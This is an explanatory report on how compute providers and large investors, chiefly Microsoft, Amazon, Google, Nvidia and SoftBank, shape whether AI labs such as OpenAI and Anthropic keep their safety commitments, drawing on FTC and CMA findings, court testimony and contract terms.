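# How compute providers and major investors affect whether AI labs keep their safety commitments

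## Who funds and supplies AI labs, and what powers that gives them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish promises about how they will test those models, protect them from theft and limit their use. These labs need more money and computing power than they can raise alone. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia, and a few large investors supply most of it, and their shares and contracts give them rights over the labs. When keeping a promise would delay a product or lose the lab a customer, whether the lab keeps it may depend on what these backers want and what their rights let them do.

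### Promises without an outside enforcer

A safety commitment is a public or contractual promise by a lab about testing, safeguards, security, permitted uses or halting work on dangerous models. Some commitments set a capability threshold, a test result at which the lab must act. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its August 2025 framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Other commitments concern security. In 2023, seven US companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, protect their model weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, from theft. A use restriction limits what customers may do with a model. A lab might, for instance, forbid them to design weapons with it.

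Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week after xAI published its threshold, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK and said the threshold did not apply to coding models. No independent body settles such disputes before a release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but both let the companies decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance. SB 53 also caps fines at $1 million per violation. According to Gallagher, Anthropic responded to SB 53 with a separate, much less detailed document, so its detailed policy stayed voluntary.

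Where the law does not require a lab to keep a safety commitment, the lab's directors can still enforce it, and employees, customers or the press can embarrass the lab for breaking it. Beyond them, only those with a relevant contract or shareholding can enforce it. A cloud company ordinarily cannot sue over a promise on a lab's website, but it can if the same promise is in its investment agreement with the lab. A supplier that can end its contract on notice may not need such a clause, because it can threaten to stop supplying the lab.

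### Money that goes out and comes back

A compute provider rents out the computing power used to train and run AI models. A strategic investor is an investor in an AI lab that also supplies the lab, sells the lab's products or competes with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both, and each develops its own AI models.

Compute providers that invest in AI labs tend to get the money back as revenue. In November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft stood to receive several times what it invested, and because cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips, some of that spending could reach Nvidia. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, the economist Baker (2026) describes a less direct route for Amazon and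 Google's parent, Alphabet: their investments also signaled confidence in Anthropic, which made other investors more willing to fund it, and Anthropic could spend that money on Amazon's and Google's data centers too.

Nvidia supports its customers with guarantees as well as cash. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a tally of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments behind new data centers, including agreements to pay landlords if tenants default. Nvidia's shareholdings in customers reached $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online map of the deals. A backer's rights depend on what it signed, which can differ from the reported figures. Francis notes that the $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI reported in July 2026 had become a signed guarantee of $105 billion by August.

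Anthropic has $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power, and about half falls due before the end of 2030. Its revenue in its latest quarter was $17 billion. Contracts for capacity are often take-or-pay, meaning that the customer must pay whether or not it uses the machines. A lab that halts a dangerous model under such a contract loses the sales and still owes the payments. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as showing $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. That would be enough for a short pause without new funding, but would not cover most of its commitments.

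### The powers a backer may hold

The table defines eight powers. The examples in its last two columns are hypothetical.

| Power | What it lets the backer do | How it could support a commitment | How it could weaken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Elect directors, or sit among them | Directors hold back a launch until the promised tests are complete | Directors replace a chief executive who keeps delaying launches |
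| Consent rights | Block named decisions, such as a merger or a restructuring | The backer vetoes a restructuring that would abolish a safety committee | The backer vetoes one that would strengthen the committee |
| Covenants | Use a stated remedy if the lab breaks a promise in a loan or investment contract | The contract repeats the lab's security promise, and a breach makes the loan repayable | The contract sets a minimum revenue that a halted launch would breach |
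| Conditional tranches | Withhold part of a promised investment until the lab meets a stated condition | The condition is a clean outside security audit | The condition is a sales target |
| Termination rights | End an agreement, for a stated cause or on notice alone | A provider drops a lab that trains a model without the promised safeguards | A provider threatens to leave unless the lab lifts a use restriction |
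| Acceptable-use terms | Suspend or drop a customer that breaks the supplier's rules on use | The rules require safety tests before very large training runs | The rules forbid the simulated attacks that the lab promised to run as tests |
| Access to information | See models, plans or accounts that outsiders cannot | The backer notices a skipped test and objects | The backer speeds up its own rival model, and the lab hurries to keep ahead |
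| Informal pressure | Press the lab with no contractual right behind the request | An executive urges the lab to fix a flaw before release | An executive hints that the next funding round depends on the launch date |

Whether a conditional tranche or a covenant is good or bad for safety depends on the condition the parties wrote. The known conditions are commercial. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts attached to the IPO filing let Google tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and AllMind lists up to $20 billion more from Amazon "on milestones". Under a revenue target, a lab that delays a model for safety reasons can lose investment as well as sales.

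A right to terminate on notice alone is easier to use than a right to terminate for breach, because the party leaving doesn't have to prove a breach. According to the investment firm Inter Capital, either side can leave one Anthropic compute contract, worth up to $45 billion over its term, on 90 days' notice. If the provider left, Anthropic would have little time to replace that much computing power.

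### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Most of these agreements are confidential. The fullest official account of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency. The FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over documents about three partnerships, and the companies did so through September 2024. The published version omits many names and terms.

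The staff found that the cloud companies had limited formal control over the labs. Amazon and Google held stock in Anthropic that carried a claim on profits but no vote on directors or other company decisions. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff thought such rights might let a cloud company influence a lab, and said the partners had used them to varying degrees.

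The commercial terms restricted the labs more. In all three partnerships, the lab committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". Google had put $2.55 billion into Anthropic by then, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One agreement in effect barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. The staff raised that clause as a competition concern, but it also matters for safety, because a lab that wanted to try a risky model on a few of its own customers first might need the partner's agreement.

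Leaving a provider was also slow and expensive. Software written for one company's chips may not run on another's, and OpenAI appears to have still been moving its work to Azure 17 months after agreeing to do so. This difficulty means that even an unspoken threat from a provider can influence a lab. The cloud companies were less exposed than the sums suggest. One wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Such a provider could tolerate a pause at the lab, or end the partnership, without losing much money, at least while computing power is scarce.

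Information went mostly to the backers. Depending on the partnership, they received model specifications, development methods, customer counts and weekly revenue figures, and engineers from one company worked inside the other. A backer with that access might well learn early that a lab was about to break a commitment. FTC staff warned that it might also use the information to build competing products.

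The study is still among the best evidence of what backers bargain for, although it concerned competition and the contracts it examined predate the much larger deals of 2025 and 2026. The law firm Troutman called the study's significance under the Trump administration uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

### What a compute provider could check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that show how much a compute provider could see and do if it wanted to hold a lab to its promises.

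As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data with locks, guards, access controls and network defenses, so whether a lab keeps its security promise depends partly on its provider. Heim and colleagues judged the usual measures sufficient against opportunistic thieves, provided the customer does its share, but insufficient against patient, well-funded experts.

A compute provider acts as a *record keeper* when it records how much computing power each customer used, which it already does for billing. It acts as a *verifier* when it checks customers' claims about who they are, whether a job is training a large model or running a finished one, and roughly how many operations the job used. It acts as an *enforcer* when it slows, limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules. Cutting off a whole account is easy and common, but blocking one particular model is much harder because the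 provider would have to look into the customer's code or data.

In 2024 a provider could not tell from outside whether a lab had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped this might change with "confidential computing", which would let a customer prove such facts without revealing its data. Without it, a provider can notice a very large training run but must rely on the lab to say whether it ran the promised tests, unless the provider's contract entitles it to the results.

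Heim and colleagues want the law to impose these duties, making the provider an intermediary between regulator and lab, much as banks are in anti-money-laundering enforcement. They separately discuss voluntary action, in which a provider could write safety requirements into its terms of service and enforce them itself. A provider can waive its own terms for a favored customer, and it has a financial incentive to do so if it owns part of the lab. A legal duty would bind the provider even when enforcement hurt its investment.

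The best-developed proposal for such a duty is modelled on the know-your-customer rules for banks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require providers to identify any customer whose use exceeds a set number of operations, keep records, report high-risk customers and refuse service when the government tells them to. They were partly concerned about Chinese access to American chips through the cloud, a gap that a US licensing rule narrowed in November 2026. They also argued that the scheme would help the government check whether labs were keeping their voluntary commitments. The scheme has an advantage over controls on chip sales because a provider can cut off rented computing power at any time, while exported chips can't be recalled.

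### The prediction that funders will not allow it

All this assumes a backer that wants the commitment kept. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that labs' backers would want the opposite. As Gallagher summarizes their argument, staying at the frontier takes billions of dollars, which only investors and compute providers can supply, and they will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On this argument, even a lab that starts out caring mainly about safety must behave like a profit maximizer or lose the resources it needs to stay there. Hermle and Leicht concluded that labs' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

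Part of this has happened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. But he and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, both attributed the pressure to competitors who would keep building. As Gallagher describes them, neither account mentions an investor or a cloud company asking for the change. That is consistent with Hermle and Leicht's view if Anthropic was anticipating its backers' wishes, but it is equally consistent with the backers having hardly mattered.

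The argument also depends on the assumption that safety costs money, which is often true. But a cloud company that sells a lab's model to its own customers has something to lose if the model is dangerous, and Hermle and Leicht themselves accept that a safe and reliable model is often the best product. It can be hard for outsiders to establish what a backer stands to lose. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that complex AI financing could make it harder for investors to tell who bears the losses.

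For each case, in AI or in an older industry, we therefore need to know whether the backer had a reason to act and whether it had the power to do so, through a vote, a contract term or a supply that the company could not quickly replace.

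## Microsoft's influence on OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has been OpenAI's largest investor since 2019 and was its exclusive supplier of computing power for several years, until January 2025. The relationship is unusually well documented. A British competition inquiry examined both companies' internal files, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought out many more. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission and that Microsoft had helped. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The exhibits and sworn testimony are still valuable, though Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support their case.

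### A safety board shared with the investor

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release (Microsoft, 2023). In its response to the British government for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in another product. It said they had already reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

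In principle, this put Microsoft in a strong position to enforce a safety commitment. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models and supplied the computers they ran on, so OpenAI would have struggled to avoid a review that Microsoft insisted on, but OpenAI had no comparable power over Microsoft.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Microsoft at first denied the claim and later confirmed it. In February 2023, Semafor had criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing that it had tested its chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there.

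Microsoft itself bypassed the safety process. It was preparing to add a chatbot to Bing and had a commercial reason to hurry. OpenAI could object, but to make Microsoft comply, it would have had to confront its main source of money and computing power.

### What Microsoft's money bought

Microsoft obtained approval rights over what the contract called "Major Decisions" when it first invested $1 billion in 2019. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 court documents and found an internal OpenAI memo listing these decisions, which included changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the outside investors, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the money, so it had an effective veto.

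The veto covered one of OpenAI's best-known safety promises, the "merge and assist" clause in its charter. Under this clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and would help it instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had made this promise a top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations. According to Tech Brew's account of his notes, he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason for caution, but the OpenAI memo supports his notes on the main point. OpenAI could still have slowed down or offered help on its own, but merging with a safer rival would have required Microsoft, its largest investor, to let another company absorb its investment.

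Microsoft had less power over who ran OpenAI. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that until 2023 Microsoft could appoint one director to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. It never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. After that, its votes mostly covered the protections that financial investors usually get, while the nonprofit ran the company. Microsoft bargained harder for access. According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report from the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had gained the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI and would later be able to place one for every ten OpenAI employees.

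Microsoft also had influence that did not depend on contract terms. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, needed to see that figure before they could justify the next investment, of perhaps as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. The evidence is second-hand, because Murati recorded what Altman said Microsoft wanted, and Altman may have had his own reasons to push for sales. If the account is accurate, the target worked much like a conditional tranche, even though it was not written into a contract.

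### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever), and three were outsiders (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo). On the night of Thursday the 16th, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that they were about to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive.

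On Friday the 17th, Murati phoned Nadella and Scott to tell them that the board was dismissing Altman, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told him. Microsoft had by then invested $13 billion and had no chance to object. The board announced the dismissal at about noon Pacific time and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, resigned from the company that day.

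Early on Saturday the 18th, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to register on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive.

On Sunday the 19th the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab.

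On Monday the 20th, a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Many employees had money as well as loyalties at stake, since OpenAI had promised them shares that would be worth little if the company collapsed. Nadella gave interviews that day. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) quotes him as saying that "surprises are bad" and reports that he signaled Microsoft would want a bigger role in governing OpenAI.

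On the morning of Tuesday the 21st, Scott said publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come. Altman was negotiating his return and texted Microsoft's executives that day about who should sit on a new board. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, that Toner and McCauley would leave, and that two outsiders, Bret Taylor and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, would join D'Angelo on the board.

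The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and Microsoft had no vote on the decision. But Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign much more credible, because it was ready to replace the salaries and shares they would lose by leaving. It also ran OpenAI's computers and had a license to its technology, so employees who moved could probably have continued much of their work. The directors had to choose between taking Altman back and keeping control of a company with few people left in it. Sutskever, who voted with the rest to reinstate Altman, testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

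It is harder to say how much of this was Microsoft's doing. After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organized the petition. But the CMA also thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. That seems right, because the staff named Microsoft in the petition as the place they would go. Without that option, some of them might have left for other labs or a new company, but few employers could have hired hundreds of researchers within days and given them enough computing power.

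The messages also show that Microsoft, a supplier with no formal role, commented on individual candidates for the new board, which would oversee a charity's safety mission. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, he testified that he objected because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers was appointed anyway. Nadella pointed out in court that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his views.

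### Whether safety was among the reasons

The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples at the time. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation, and he suspected "jealousies".

Some of the details that came out later concern safety. At the request of other directors, Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. Murati testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's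 launch from social media. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology.

The journalist Keach Hagey reports two more of the directors' complaints in a book about Altman, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). The directors found that Altman had misrepresented whether some enhancements to GPT-4 had passed safety review, and that he had not told them about Microsoft's test in India. The CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft. Hagey's account doesn't quite contradict this, because the directors objected to Altman's silence about the test, but it suggests that Microsoft's conduct was part of the background to the dismissal.

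Other grievances were ordinary management disputes. Murati complained that how Altman ran the company had caused years of dysfunction and that Brockman went around her to Altman. Sutskever was reportedly upset that Altman had promoted Pachocki.

The directors probably dismissed Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including what he said about safety reviews. They were not trying to stop a particular release, so the dismissal in November 2023 did not directly test a safety commitment, but it did test the board that was supposed to enforce all of them. The board kept its reasons vague, which made it easy for Microsoft to treat the matter as a question of competence. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted people mature enough to make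 sure that OpenAI didn't "blow up". Microsoft therefore helped to reverse the dismissal without having to take a position on safety. Nadella said he feared that OpenAI's researchers would end up working for Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft's formal position hardly changed afterwards. It gained a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024.

### Influence without control

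The November crisis led the CMA to open an investigation on 8 December 2023. British merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy (for example through a veto), from de facto control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft conceded that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether it had since acquired de facto control.

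In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. It did find that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. This influence came from Microsoft's investment, computing power and rights over OpenAI's technology. The published decision omits many of the details, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of computing power to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that arrangements of this kind had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds.

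OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. By September 2024 it was giving the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its hold over five "critical inputs", which are not named in the published text. The two companies were renegotiating by then, and OpenAI may have wanted the regulator's help.

The finding is limited evidence about safety because the CMA was examining OpenAI's behavior in the market. OpenAI also told the CMA early on that OpenAI alone decided how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. The CMA judged the partnership as it stood in early 2025, after OpenAI had found new investors and gained some freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Some critics questioned whether politics had influenced the decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal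 with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who thought that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator.

### The AGI clause

One term of the partnership appeared to limit Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable ...", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Microsoft could use and sell what OpenAI built before AGI but had no right to AGI itself, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it.

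The companies later added a financial test. Under their 2023 agreement, The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through each version. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at that time, so the test meant Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay it in full. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had written in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining".

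In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to change its corporate form, and Microsoft used the negotiations to secure its access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Even then, Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The license now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft would lose some rights early if the panel verified AGI, including access to OpenAI's confidential research methods that would otherwise last through 2030.

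On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April, they amended the agreement again. OpenAI would make its payments to Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and others took this wording to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

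| Term | From October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Runs through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032; not exclusive |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030 at the same rate, up to a total cap |
| Share of revenue that Microsoft pays OpenAI | Continues | Ends |
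| Where developers can buy access to OpenAI's models | Only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| Effect of declaring AGI | Ends several of Microsoft's rights, once the panel agrees | None on payments or on the length of the license |

In October OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), and GeekWire cites a report that puts the cap on these payments at $38 billion. According to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), Microsoft had complained about OpenAI's deal with Amazon but did not sue. The April amendment permitted what OpenAI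 was already doing with other cloud providers.

### Safety protection or bargaining tool

The AGI clause was arguably a safety protection. Under the original terms, OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI. OpenAI's founders thought AGI could be extremely dangerous and put a nonprofit in charge so that no one would have to develop it for profit. A permanent license would have undermined that by letting an investor deploy the most powerful models whatever the nonprofit thought of the risks. The India test shows that this could have happened.

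The clause was badly designed for the purpose, however. It did not require OpenAI to test anything, add safeguards or pause. A declaration would have changed who could use a model, but OpenAI could have kept selling it. The threshold was also too high, because a model might help people build weapons or break into networks long before it could do most economically valuable work. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have kept its rights to such a model. The $100 billion test made this worse, because the ability to earn profits is a poor measure of danger.

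The companies' behavior fits the bargaining view better. Before October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), people saw OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI gave up that power in October 2025, when it needed Microsoft's consent. In April 2026 the two companies replaced what remained of the AGI clause with fixed dates and a payment cap, in a deal that also let OpenAI sell through Microsoft's competitors. Noles (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract*, argues that the simpler terms made OpenAI easier to finance because investors could value it without guessing when someone might declare AGI. The published terms did not give OpenAI's board another way to withhold a dangerous model from Microsoft.

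The people who wrote the clause in 2019 may have been sincere. But if a contract lets its two parties amend it between themselves, a company can sell a safety protection as easily as any other contractual right. Enforcing the clause would also have required directors willing to cut off OpenAI's largest investor, and after November 2023 they had good reason to expect many of their own staff to side with Microsoft.

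## Funding conditions that reshaped OpenAI

OpenAI was negotiating its new corporate form with Microsoft under a deadline. Other investors had made part of their funding depend on the change, so a long delay could have cost OpenAI billions of dollars.

### Capped returns and a duty to the mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and exclude "the private gain of any person", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring. In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary to help pay for its research, and the nonprofit owned and oversaw it, according to CSET (2024), a research center at Georgetown University.

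Investors in the subsidiary were entitled to a share of its profits, up to a cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that any profit above 100 times the value of their original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, so an investor with a $10 million holding could have received up to $1 billion. The cap was mostly meant to share the wealth that AGI might create, but it also had some bearing on safety, because an investor who had reached it would gain nothing from further profits and so had less reason to push the company to take risks for them.

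The subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that set out how it was run, protected the charitable mission more directly. Not For Private Gain describes this protection as a primary duty to advance that mission. If OpenAI delayed a product for safety reasons, investors had no grounds to complain that it should have put their returns first.

Unlike most safety commitments, this one had an outside enforcer, Delaware's attorney general, who represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

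### Two deadlines

On 2 October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that OpenAI planned to become a more conventional for-profit company, and that investors could ask for their money back if it had not done so within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* says only some of the investors had this right, and that they could also renegotiate. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reports that the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI missed the deadline.

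These accounts may describe different investors' terms, or different parts of the same terms. Under any of them, OpenAI could have owed up to $6.6 billion from October 2026. It expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, so it would have struggled to repay that without new investors.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set an earlier deadline and put more money behind it. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would arrange $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI's for-profit arm completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out its profits.

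OpenAI would have received up to $40 billion if it restructured and $20 billion if it did not. The difference of up to $20 billion was about three times the whole October 2024 round. Other investors might have made up part of it, because SoftBank planned to pass up to $10 billion of the investment to them, and their money would not have reduced SoftBank's own $10 billion if OpenAI missed the deadline.

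SoftBank's published condition was about how OpenAI divided its profits and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. According to Verdict's summary of a report in The Information, SoftBank's board approved the final $22.5 billion in October 2025 on condition that the restructuring make an eventual stock-market listing possible. This condition was broader, but a company can list its shares while someone else keeps the power to choose its directors.

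OpenAI had told the investors in 2024 that it would restructure, so they did not force the idea on an unwilling company. They may only have wanted protection in case it failed to restructure. But once OpenAI had accepted the money on these terms, abandoning the plan became very expensive.

### What the attorneys general preserved

OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, which was more than SoftBank's published condition required. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after the funding round closed, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, after both attorneys general had pressed the company, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

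OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. It will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held around 47%. SoftBank made its last payment on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), and its stake reached about 11%.

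| Matter | Before the restructuring | What investors' reported terms required | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Profit above the cap goes to the nonprofit | A new way of dividing profits | No cap; the nonprofit holds ordinary shares |
| Control | Nonprofit controls the business | No known demand to end this | Nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors |
| Directors' duty | Mission above all else | No known demand | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance of interests elsewhere |
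| Listing | Investors hold capped rights to profits | A structure that allows a listing | Ordinary shares that the company can list |

OpenAI could satisfy both the investors and the attorneys general because they mostly wanted different things. One aim of Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, and she hired an independent financial adviser to help analyze the deal. But neither attorney general required OpenAI to keep the profit cap.

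The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ties the nonprofit's powers to a special class of shares called Class N. While it holds these shares, the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most kinds of new stock that vote on directors. The nonprofit can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive. Someone else could therefore force out a cautious director, although only the nonprofit could choose the replacement.

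The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

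California can take a dispute over these terms to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. That makes the terms more durable than the AGI clause, which OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite between themselves. OpenAI still has some ways to avoid them. The nonprofit's board can give up its Class N shares. It must give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its sole right to appoint directors, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general an explicit veto. OpenAI must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. An attorney general who objected would probably have to rely on the state's general powers over charities.

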